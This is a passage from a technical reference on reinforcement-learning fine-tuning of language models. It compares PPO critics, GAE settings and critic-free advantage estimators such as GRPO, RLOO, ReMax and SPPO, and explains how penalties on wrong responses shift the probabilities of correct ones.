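| Summaries, Pythia | 67.6% | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 29.2% | 7.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Dialogue, Llama | 32.0% | 20.3 points | 3.0 points |

Ahmadian and colleagues took these results as support for treating the response as one action, and added that the token penalties are not meaningful rewards. But switching to the vanilla policy gradient removed most of PPO's deficit, even though the critic still predicted a value at every token. The vanilla policy gradient differs from PPO in having $\lambda = 1$, no clip and no importance ratio. Since clipping had little effect, the most likely cause of the deficit is the bias from a lower $\lambda$.

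PPO's responses in the Llama dialogue runs were also very short, averaging 16.5 tokens compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient. Shrinking responses became a much more serious problem when developers applied PPO to long reasoning.

### Repairing the critic for long responses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defended the critic. The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar sources. With standard PPO, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell from the start.

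They traced the collapse to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it gives lower scores to text that breaks off early. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise through the response even when the reasoning makes no progress. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error, and GAE adds these up, so the earliest tokens receive the largest false advantages. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens shortens the responses.

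Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- *Value pretraining* holds the policy fixed at first, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their actual rewards until its errors are low. Only then does the policy start to learn.
- *Decoupled GAE* uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems, the critic-free method GRPO solved 35.8%, and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. (The paper's headline improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 compares runs with different limits.)

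With the policy's $\lambda$ set to 0.9, VC-PPO scored 34.3%. It scored 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. This contradicts the 2024 result that 1 was best. Response length is a plausible reason. In a response of several thousand tokens, much more can happen by chance after an early token, so lower variance may be worth some bias if the critic is reasonably accurate.

When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later text bias the update, because those predictions remain in the advantage estimate and depend on the chosen token. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) advises against lowering $\lambda$ for this reason. Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that an arbitrary critic adds no bias when $\lambda$ is below 1, but it covers only the prediction subtracted before each token.

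A month after VC-PPO, an overlapping ByteDance team extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length of the response, $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The weights in GAE add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly how many tokens ahead an advantage reaches. At a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, this is 20 tokens. The formula instead sets this reach to 5% of the response length, which is about 50 tokens for a 1,000-token response ($\lambda = 0.98$) and about 500 for a 10,000-token response ($\lambda = 0.998$).

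The final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first token. In both examples its weight there, $\lambda^l$, is about two billionths. Credit for early reasoning therefore comes almost entirely from the critic, which makes the critic's accuracy essential. The scores on AIME 2024, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fit this account:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
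| DAPO, a critic-free refinement of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |

VAPO includes four other changes that have little to do with the critic, and removing any one of them lowered its score by 5 to 14 points. Two of these, a higher upper limit for the clip and equal weight for every token in a batch, come from DAPO. Another adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct responses, and without it VAPO still scored 54. The better critic therefore probably accounts for only part of VAPO's lead over DAPO.

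VAPO's recipe has not worked equally well in every setting. When Wang and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models, VAPO averaged 32.0% on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6% for plain PPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO averaged 37.6% and plain PPO 37.5%.

### Better critics

Making the critic larger does not reliably help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy. All sizes had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. Shan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is predicting a value in one pass through the network. Judging a partial proof may require many steps of reasoning, and one pass allows only a fixed number, however large the network is.

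Their alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. It judges segments of the response, and its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random choice. Training with it took about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO.

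Wang and colleagues kept the single pass but changed what the critic adds up. For a reward of 0 or 1, they show that each token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{incorrect})}.$$

In the three-token example from the previous section, "multiply" raises the true value from 0.25 to 0.75, so the odds rise from 1/3 to 3. They rise ninefold because every correct response continues with "multiply" after "So", but only one in nine incorrect responses does. An ordinary critic predicts each value separately, while the TPPO critic outputs one number at each position, adds it to the previous ones and converts the total into a probability. Both learn from the same final rewards.

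The critic's training loss also matters. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and trains the critic to give each bin a probability, with the target spread smoothly over neighbouring bins. The value estimate is the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities, and the rest of PPO stays the same. An ordinary critic was overconfident about partial responses that would probably fail, and the new loss reduced this error. Using just two bins, for success and failure, did not improve average accuracy, so the gain didn't come from classification alone. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, *Start Classifying* found that a $\lambda$ of 1 worked best for the policy.

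Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI gave the critic information that the policy did not have, such as the reference answer. This is legitimate because a baseline may depend on anything that the current token does not influence. In their Sudoku task, the critic received the completed grid, so it could judge a move without solving the puzzle. The extra information helped in all four experiments, most of all in Sudoku. In a task where the policy predicted the inputs and outputs of programs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than a baseline equal to the average reward of a group of responses. A critic given the other responses in the group and their rewards did better than both.

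A critic can also help when the rewards are unreliable. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trained models on answers chosen by majority vote among a model's own attempts, so some of the "correct" answers were wrong. Its critic compresses its representation of the text to discard irrelevant detail, and an additional loss directs it to the tokens where a language model's predictions are most uncertain. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had an average score of 22.4% before this training. GRPO reduced the score to 14.4% and PPO reduced it to 20.6%, while VRPO raised it to 25.1%.

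### Token-level actions or poor critics?

Four of these projects compared an ordinary critic, an improved critic and a method without a critic. The table gives their average scores in percent. Each row uses different models and tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Improved critic | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, improved critic | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 37.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 (GRPO) |
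| Classification (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 15.9 | 18.7 | 16.0 (DAPO) |
| Written reasoning (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 50.4 | 51.9 | 50.2 (GRPO) |
| VRPO (Qwen3-8B) | 34.6 | 38.1 | 35.2 (GRPO) |

In every row, the ordinary critic did about as well as no critic, and the improved critic did better than both. All of these versions of PPO assign advantages within the response, so the results suggest that PPO's failures came mainly from the critics and how it used them.

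Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by also testing SPPO, which keeps a critic but treats the whole response as one action. Across four settings, SPPO's average mathematics score ranged from 0.1 points lower to 1.4 points higher than plain PPO's. Improving the token-level critic instead raised the average by 7.0 to 10.1 points.

Critics may succeed without identifying the decisive tokens. In a test with a fixed policy, TPPO's critic correctly predicted the direction of a change in value 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. *Start Classifying* and *Le Critique* both set $\lambda$ to 1, so in those experiments the critic helped only by supplying a better baseline.

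The evidence that a critic is worth the extra computation is also weaker than the evidence that critics can work. The critic that writes out its reasoning beat GRPO by 1.7 points, but the comparison did not let GRPO use that extra computation to generate more responses.

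## How is a single advantage computed for a whole response?

A sequence-level advantage is a response's reward minus a baseline, which should be close to the prompt's value. That value isn't known exactly, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it and how much computation they use to do so.

Suppose the policy generates four responses to a mathematics problem and a verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, from each reward is called *centering*. It gives the correct response an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect response an advantage of −0.25.

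The average squared advantage is a rough guide to how noisy the updates are. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$ and the baseline is a fixed number $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

The first term is the same for every baseline. The second is the extra noise from a baseline that differs from the prompt's value.

### A running average of rewards

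The simplest baseline is the average of all the rewards so far in training. Ahmadian and colleagues write it as

$$b = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x^s, y^s),$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps. It requires one response per prompt and no extra model, but it gives every prompt the same baseline. If the policy has solved half of its problems so far, a correct response receives 0.5 and an incorrect one −0.5, whether the problem is easy or hard.

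If the baseline is a running average reward of 0.5, a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time has an average squared advantage of 0.25. With the problem's exact value of 0.95 as the baseline, it would be 0.0475. The running average also lags behind an improving policy because it includes rewards from early in training.

### The reward of the most likely response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, estimate a separate baseline for each prompt from one extra response. The program samples one response in the usual way and generates another by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. (This usually approximates the most likely complete response, though it doesn't always find it.) The advantage is

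$$A = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

Only the sampled response trains the policy. The greedy response does not depend on which tokens the program sampled, so using its reward as a baseline adds no bias.

In preliminary tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE without a baseline failed to raise the reward effectively and its gradients varied widely, while ReMax trained stably. Li and colleagues also prove that their baseline reduces variance in a very simple case, where the response is one of two possible tokens and the better token has a probability of at most 0.5. They also derive the best possible baseline, an average of the rewards with each response weighted by the squared length of its gradient, but they consider it impractical to compute.

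ReMax suits reward models, whose scores can take many values. With a verifier, its baseline is the greedy response's reward, which can only be 0 or 1. If the greedy response in the example is wrong, the four advantages are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as without a baseline. If it is right, they are 0, −1, −1 and −1. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the average squared advantage is 0.5 in either case, twice the 0.25 it would be if the baseline were the policy's exact expected reward.

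Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ReMax and with PPO on conversations about being helpful and harmless, and both methods reached an average reward of 5.13. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's response 63.6% of the time when comparing the two methods on a separate set of 805 questions. ReMax's responses to the conversation prompts were longer, at 178 tokens compared with 132, and length may have influenced GPT-4's judgments.

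### The mean of the other responses

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

In the example, the correct response scored 1 and the other three scored 0, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. For each incorrect response, the other three scored 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3, so its advantage is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

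These numbers are the centered advantages multiplied by 4/3. To see why, let $m$ be the mean of the whole group. The rewards of the other responses add up to $Gm - R_i$, which gives

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{Gm - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - m).$$

The factor is the same for every response in the group. If all groups are the same size, the RLOO and centering updates therefore point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude, which the learning rate can offset.

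Subtracting the group mean violates the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because the mean includes the response's own reward. This only shrinks the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its correct size, or three quarters for a group of four. RLOO leaves the response's own reward out of the mean, so its average gradient has the correct size.

RLOO's baseline is still an estimate from few samples. With 0 or 1 rewards, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p) \times G/(G-1)$. For a group of four, that is a third more than it would be with the exact expected reward as the baseline, and for a group of 64 it is 1/63 more. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that every response in the group helps train the policy, whereas ReMax discards its greedy response after computing the baseline.

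### The group mean and standard deviation

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which centers the rewards and then divides by their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In the example, the squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct response and 0.0625 for each of the other three. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response receives 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one receives −0.58. Some programs divide by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5.

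When all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, as with RLOO. Otherwise, the division changes how much each prompt counts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantage estimates in groups with mixed results have a bias that depends on the prompt's difficulty.

Shao and colleagues gave three reasons for replacing PPO's critic with a group of responses. A critic takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Finally, reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, so it is natural to use their scores to compare responses.

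The program gives $A_i$ to every token of response $i$. It then maximizes the expected average, over the $G$ responses in the group, of

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ work as in PPO, separately for each token. Dividing by the response's length, $|y_i|$, makes each response count as the average of its tokens, which affects how strongly a long response changes the policy. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

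$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where both probabilities are for token $t$ of response $i$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 1/3 and the reference model gives it 1/6, then $D$ is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. It is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise, whereas the token penalty in PPO can turn into a bonus. GRPO also keeps the penalty out of the reward, so it doesn't enter the advantage.

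In the original experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using a learned reward model. They sampled 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

Training used only one update after each round of sampling, so every importance ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. Apart from the drift penalty, the method was REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaled advantage and an average over each response's tokens.

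### A batch-wide mean

A group baseline requires several responses per prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, proposed a method that can work with one. It subtracts the mean of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

$$A_t^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}, \qquad A_t = R - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}.$$

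The sum is the total drift penalty for the current token and all later ones. All tokens in a response share the same advantage unless this penalty is included, in which case their advantages can differ slightly.

If half the responses in the batch are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. A correct response then receives an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one −1, regardless of the prompt. A batch-wide mean tracks an improving policy better than a running average does, but like the running average, it ignores differences in difficulty between prompts.

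Hu and colleagues compared the methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 general prompts:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score on Chat-Arena-Hard | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |

They concluded that general tasks don't need groups. For harder reasoning, they recommend a second version that subtracts the group mean and then normalizes over the batch. If the centered rewards in the batch have a standard deviation of 0.4, the correct response in the example receives 0.75/0.4 = 1.88 and each incorrect one receives −0.63. Every group has the same divisor, so the relative sizes of the centered advantages do not change.

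Hu and colleagues tested the second version on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solves mathematics problems with Python. It averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The second version also used a different drift penalty than GRPO, so the estimator may not account for the whole difference.

The advice to use rewards of −1 and 1 with the first version is puzzling, because subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for those rewards as for 0 and 1. The choice matters only because doubling the gap between the rewards halves the weight of the drift penalty.

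### A critic that reads only the prompt

A critic can also supply a baseline for each prompt without a group. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the chance of success, $V(x)$, from the prompt alone. The critic learns from the 0 or 1 reward, $R$, with *binary cross-entropy*, a standard loss for predicting probabilities. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, $R - V(x)$. The policy's objective keeps PPO's clip and token-level importance ratios.

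Wang and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table gives their average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| ReMax | 46.74 | 57.09 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
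| SPPO with a smaller critic (1.5 billion) | – | 58.56 |

At 7 billion parameters, SPPO's lead over GRPO comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. SPPO scored 50.8% on it and GRPO scored 47.1%. On the other four tests, they tied twice and GRPO was slightly ahead twice. The smaller model's lead also comes mostly from AIME 2024. These results are stronger evidence that SPPO can match GRPO's accuracy than that it can exceed it.

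To check the critic, Wang and colleagues compared its predictions for 200 prompts with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts and found a correlation of 0.64. The critic ranked problems fairly well, but its predictions covered too narrow a range, from about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved to about 0.8 for those it almost always solved.

For the problem in the example, with a true value of 0.25, such a critic might predict 0.55, giving advantages of 0.45 for a correct response and −0.55 for an incorrect one. On a problem that the policy never solves, every response would receive an advantage of about −0.5 instead of the correct zero. These errors cancel on average but add noise. When every response fails, GRPO gives exactly zero because all the responses in the group score the same.

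### Does SPPO solve credit assignment?

SPPO avoids having to predict the value of a partial response, but it does not identify which steps were responsible for the outcome. Wang and colleagues write that it "effectively solves the temporal credit assignment problem", but by their own account, a correct answer reinforces every step equally and a wrong answer penalizes every step. In the three-token example, SPPO would still penalize "multiply" whenever the last token was wrong.

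The SPPO paper attributes PPO's poor results to a "tail effect". It plots the predictions of PPO's token-level critic for ten randomly chosen problems, and the predictions for correct and incorrect responses overlap until the last few tokens. SPPO's critic does not take the response as input, so it cannot have this problem.

The plots are good evidence that PPO's critic was poor, but they do not show that PPO was wrong to treat each token as an action. Wang and colleagues blame PPO's failure on the bias of GAE, yet they ran PPO with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, which removes that bias. They also object that the advantage shrinks near the end of a correct response, but it should shrink if the answer is already settled, because the remaining tokens can change little.

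Performance still collapsed when PPO's token-level critic was trained with SPPO's loss, and the run was stopped after 500 steps. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the token-level critic was a noisier baseline than a prediction from the prompt.

Evidence from other tasks is more favourable to SPPO. Wang and colleagues built five simulated control problems with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, including a hopping robot and a car that must climb a hill. On those two, PPO stayed at or near zero while SPPO learned to succeed. But in the TPPO experiments on mathematics, a more accurate token-level critic improved on plain PPO much more than SPPO did. A baseline from the prompt is therefore a good alternative to an inaccurate token-level critic, but not necessarily to an accurate one.

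### Sampling and memory costs

The methods save memory by dropping the critic or save sampling by using fewer responses per prompt. The table compares them and shows the advantage each gives to a correct and an incorrect response in the example. It assumes that the running average and the batch mean are both 0.5, the greedy response is wrong, and SPPO's critic predicts 0.55.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Trains a critic? | Correct | Incorrect |
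|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 1 | No | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | No | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | $G$ | No | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | $G$ | No | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++, first version | 1 or more | No | 1 | −1 |
| SPPO | 1 | Yes | 0.45 | −0.55 |

Li and colleagues estimated that removing the critic halves PPO's memory use, since a network in training takes more than four times as much memory as one that only generates text. On four 80 GB GPUs, PPO ran out of memory when training Llama 2, while ReMax, which has no critic, could train on 104 responses at a time. With some data moved to CPU memory, PPO could train on 120 responses at a time and ReMax on 160.

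Time depends on how long generation takes compared with *backpropagation*, the computation of gradients. PPO generates one response and trains two networks, while ReMax generates two responses and trains one:

$$t_{\text{PPO}} = t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}}, \qquad t_{\text{ReMax}} = 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}.$$

ReMax is faster than PPO only if generation takes less time than backpropagation through one network. That was true in the Llama 2 tests, where samples had 512 tokens. Per step, PPO spent 5.1 seconds on generation and 52.9 on backpropagation, while ReMax spent 10.6 and 25.8. ReMax also used larger batches, and a pass through the data took it 2.8 hours, compared with 6.0 for PPO. If long reasoning made generation take twice as long as backpropagation through one network, the formulas would give 4 units of time for PPO and 5 for ReMax.

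A critic-based method can also use a critic smaller than the policy. Pairing SPPO's 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic cut peak memory by 12.8% with no loss of accuracy. Predicting whether a problem is solvable apparently requires a less capable model than solving it.

Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. GRPO generated eight responses per prompt, so SPPO made more updates in the same time. But every response in a group helps train the policy. A budget of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts once or 16 prompts 64 times. Larger groups give better baselines but cover fewer prompts, and the best group size depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty and how many good prompts are available.

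### Estimators in current models

Developers still use GRPO to train large open-weight models, whose parameters they publish for download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a series of models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and programming, each with supervised training and then GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier models.

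GRPO did not produce the final model directly. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists through *on-policy distillation*, which replaced the stage in which earlier models learned from a mixture of tasks by reinforcement learning. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist at each position. A common implementation treats the following number as a token-level advantage:

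$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A token's advantage is positive when the specialist gives the sampled token a higher probability than the final model does. DeepSeek found that this estimate was too noisy and often made training unstable, so it compared the two models' probabilities for every possible token instead. The final model therefore learned from a separate signal at every token, while the specialists had learned from one advantage per response.

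*RynnBrain* (2026), an open model for reasoning about the physical world, also uses GRPO and normalizes each response's reward with the group mean and standard deviation. Its groups have five responses, compared with 64 in the original GRPO experiment.

Training libraries make it easy to switch between estimators. In Swift, the estimator is a single setting, and the defaults are GRPO and division by the group's standard deviation, according to the *REINFORCE++* documentation page. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses another objective, which it labels "Kimi", the name of Moonshot AI's open-weight models. This objective also uses a separate baseline for each prompt, estimated from samples.

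## How does an advantage change the probability of a response?

A positive advantage makes a sampled response more probable, and a negative advantage makes it less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, raising the probability of one response lowers the combined probability of the others, and lowering it does the reverse. The responses also share the neural network's parameters, so a penalty on a wrong response can lower the probability of a similar correct one.

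### One update with three possible responses

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses to a prompt. Response A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2. Only A is correct and earns a reward of 1, so the prompt's value is 0.5. The advantage is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and C.

The policy stores a raw score, or *logit*, for each response. The *softmax* function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

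$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the program samples response $i$, a policy gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the logit of response $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k = \alpha A_i\,(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - \pi_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ is 1 for the sampled response and 0 for the others. The expected change weights these steps by the probability of sampling each response. Since the advantages average to zero, it simplifies to $\alpha\,\pi_k A_k$. With a learning rate of 1, the numbers are:

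| | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected logit change | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

B and C have the same advantage, but B's logit falls further because the policy samples B more often. Sampling also limits how fast the policy learns from rare successes. If A had a probability of 0.01, its advantage would be 0.99, but its logit would rise by only about 0.01 on average.

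### Where the probability of a penalized response goes

An actual update uses only the responses that the program sampled. Suppose it samples only C. C's logit changes by −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.40, while A's rises by 0.25 and B's by 0.15. The new probabilities are about 0.57 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.12 for C, so A gains nearly nine tenths of the 0.08 that C loses.

A gained the most because it was already likely, not because it was correct. If B had been the correct response, A would still have gained most of the probability that C lost.

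When an output is penalized, the likeliest of the other outputs always gains probability, and it gains more if the penalized output was unlikely. Less likely outputs can lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second is correct, so a wrong response has an advantage of −0.2. If the program samples the third response, the probabilities become about 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08. The correct response loses a little probability because its logit rises less than the first response's. The expected update still favours the correct response, since the program will sometimes sample it and will often sample and penalize the first response. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses.

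Penalizing the most likely output has the opposite effect and makes the probabilities more even. If A were wrong and received an advantage of −0.5, the probabilities would move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. The usual measure of this spread is *entropy*, which is high when many outputs are about equally likely and zero when one output is certain.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observed both effects in training. They changed the size of the penalty for selected tokens in wrong responses. Entropy rose when they penalized high-probability tokens more and fell when they penalized low-probability tokens more.

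### Responses that share tokens and parameters

In the three-response example, each response has its own logit. A language model instead produces a logit for each possible next token, so two responses that begin with the same tokens share the probabilities of those tokens.

The word problem from earlier in this reference shows the consequence. Suppose the model writes "So multiply" and then a wrong number instead of "12". The prompt's value is 0.25, so every token receives −0.25. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities along the correct response change as follows:

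| | "So" | "multiply" | "12" | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| After | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.094 |

The penalty makes "12" more likely at the last position, as it should, but it also makes "So" and "multiply" less likely. The correct response contains both words, so it becomes less probable overall, even though the program penalized a different response.

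Responses with different wording can affect each other too, because the same parameters produce them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, worked out how much a penalty on one token of a wrong response lowers the log-probability of a token in a correct one. In a simplified model of the network's last layer, the effect is proportional to

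$$\langle e_{+} - \pi_{+},\; e_{-} - \pi_{-}\rangle \times \langle h_{+},\, h_{-}\rangle.$$

The plus sign marks the correct response and the minus sign marks the wrong one. The vector $h$ is the network's internal representation of the text so far, $\pi$ is its list of next-token probabilities, and $e$ is a list with 1 for the token the network generated and 0 elsewhere. Angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way.

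If the two texts have similar internal vectors and continue with the same token, the product is positive and the penalty makes the correct response less likely. If they continue with different tokens, the first factor is often negative, and the penalty then makes the correct response more likely. In the word problem, the first factor is 0.5 for "So", 0.89 for "multiply" and −0.375 for the last token, so the penalty makes the correct response less likely overall.

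Deng and colleagues measured the effect in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong responses. For each question, they started from the original parameters, took one GRPO step, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. Some correct responses gained very little probability, and in a distilled DeepSeek model, many lost probability. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*.

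Correct responses usually gained much more probability when the step ignored the wrong responses. But in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some correct responses gained less without the penalties on wrong ones, so penalties can also help.

The smallest gains occurred on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right. One wrong response had the correct answer in the wrong format. Another, to a question that asked for the number of odd primes below 30, used the right method but omitted 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The most harmful penalties were on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct response also used.

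*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a later analysis of models that call search tools, finds that the displacement gets worse when the correct and wrong responses are similar or when the wrong response has a low probability.

### Softening the penalties

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without penalties. Correct responses to the training questions gained more probability than they did with penalties, but the model was less accurate on new questions, averaging 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO.

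Their alternative, NTHR, reduces the penalty only for the tokens where it would most lower the probability of the correct responses in the same group. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
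| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The improvements are consistent but depend partly on very small tests. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes mainly from AMC, a competition test on which it solved five more of the 40 problems. It did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the larger tests, MATH500 and Olympiad.

In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to the tokens of correct responses. Most tokens had almost no effect on the probability of the correct responses. Training only on the small set with large effects gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. They then changed each weight in that set by 10%, either increasing it for tokens that raise the probability of correct responses and reducing it for tokens that lower that probability, or doing the reverse.

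The table reports *greedy* accuracy and *Pass@$k$*. Greedy accuracy comes from one response made of the most likely token at each step. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, so a high Pass@256 requires some diversity among the responses.

| Model and training | Greedy, six tests | Pass@1, three tests | Pass@256, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
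| Math-1.5B, GRPO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Math-1.5B, favouring tokens that raise correct responses | 36.3 | 18.1 | 73.6 |
| Math-1.5B, favouring tokens that lower them | 36.4 | 21.9 | 76.7 |
| Math-7B, GRPO | 42.7 | 28.6 | 79.2 |
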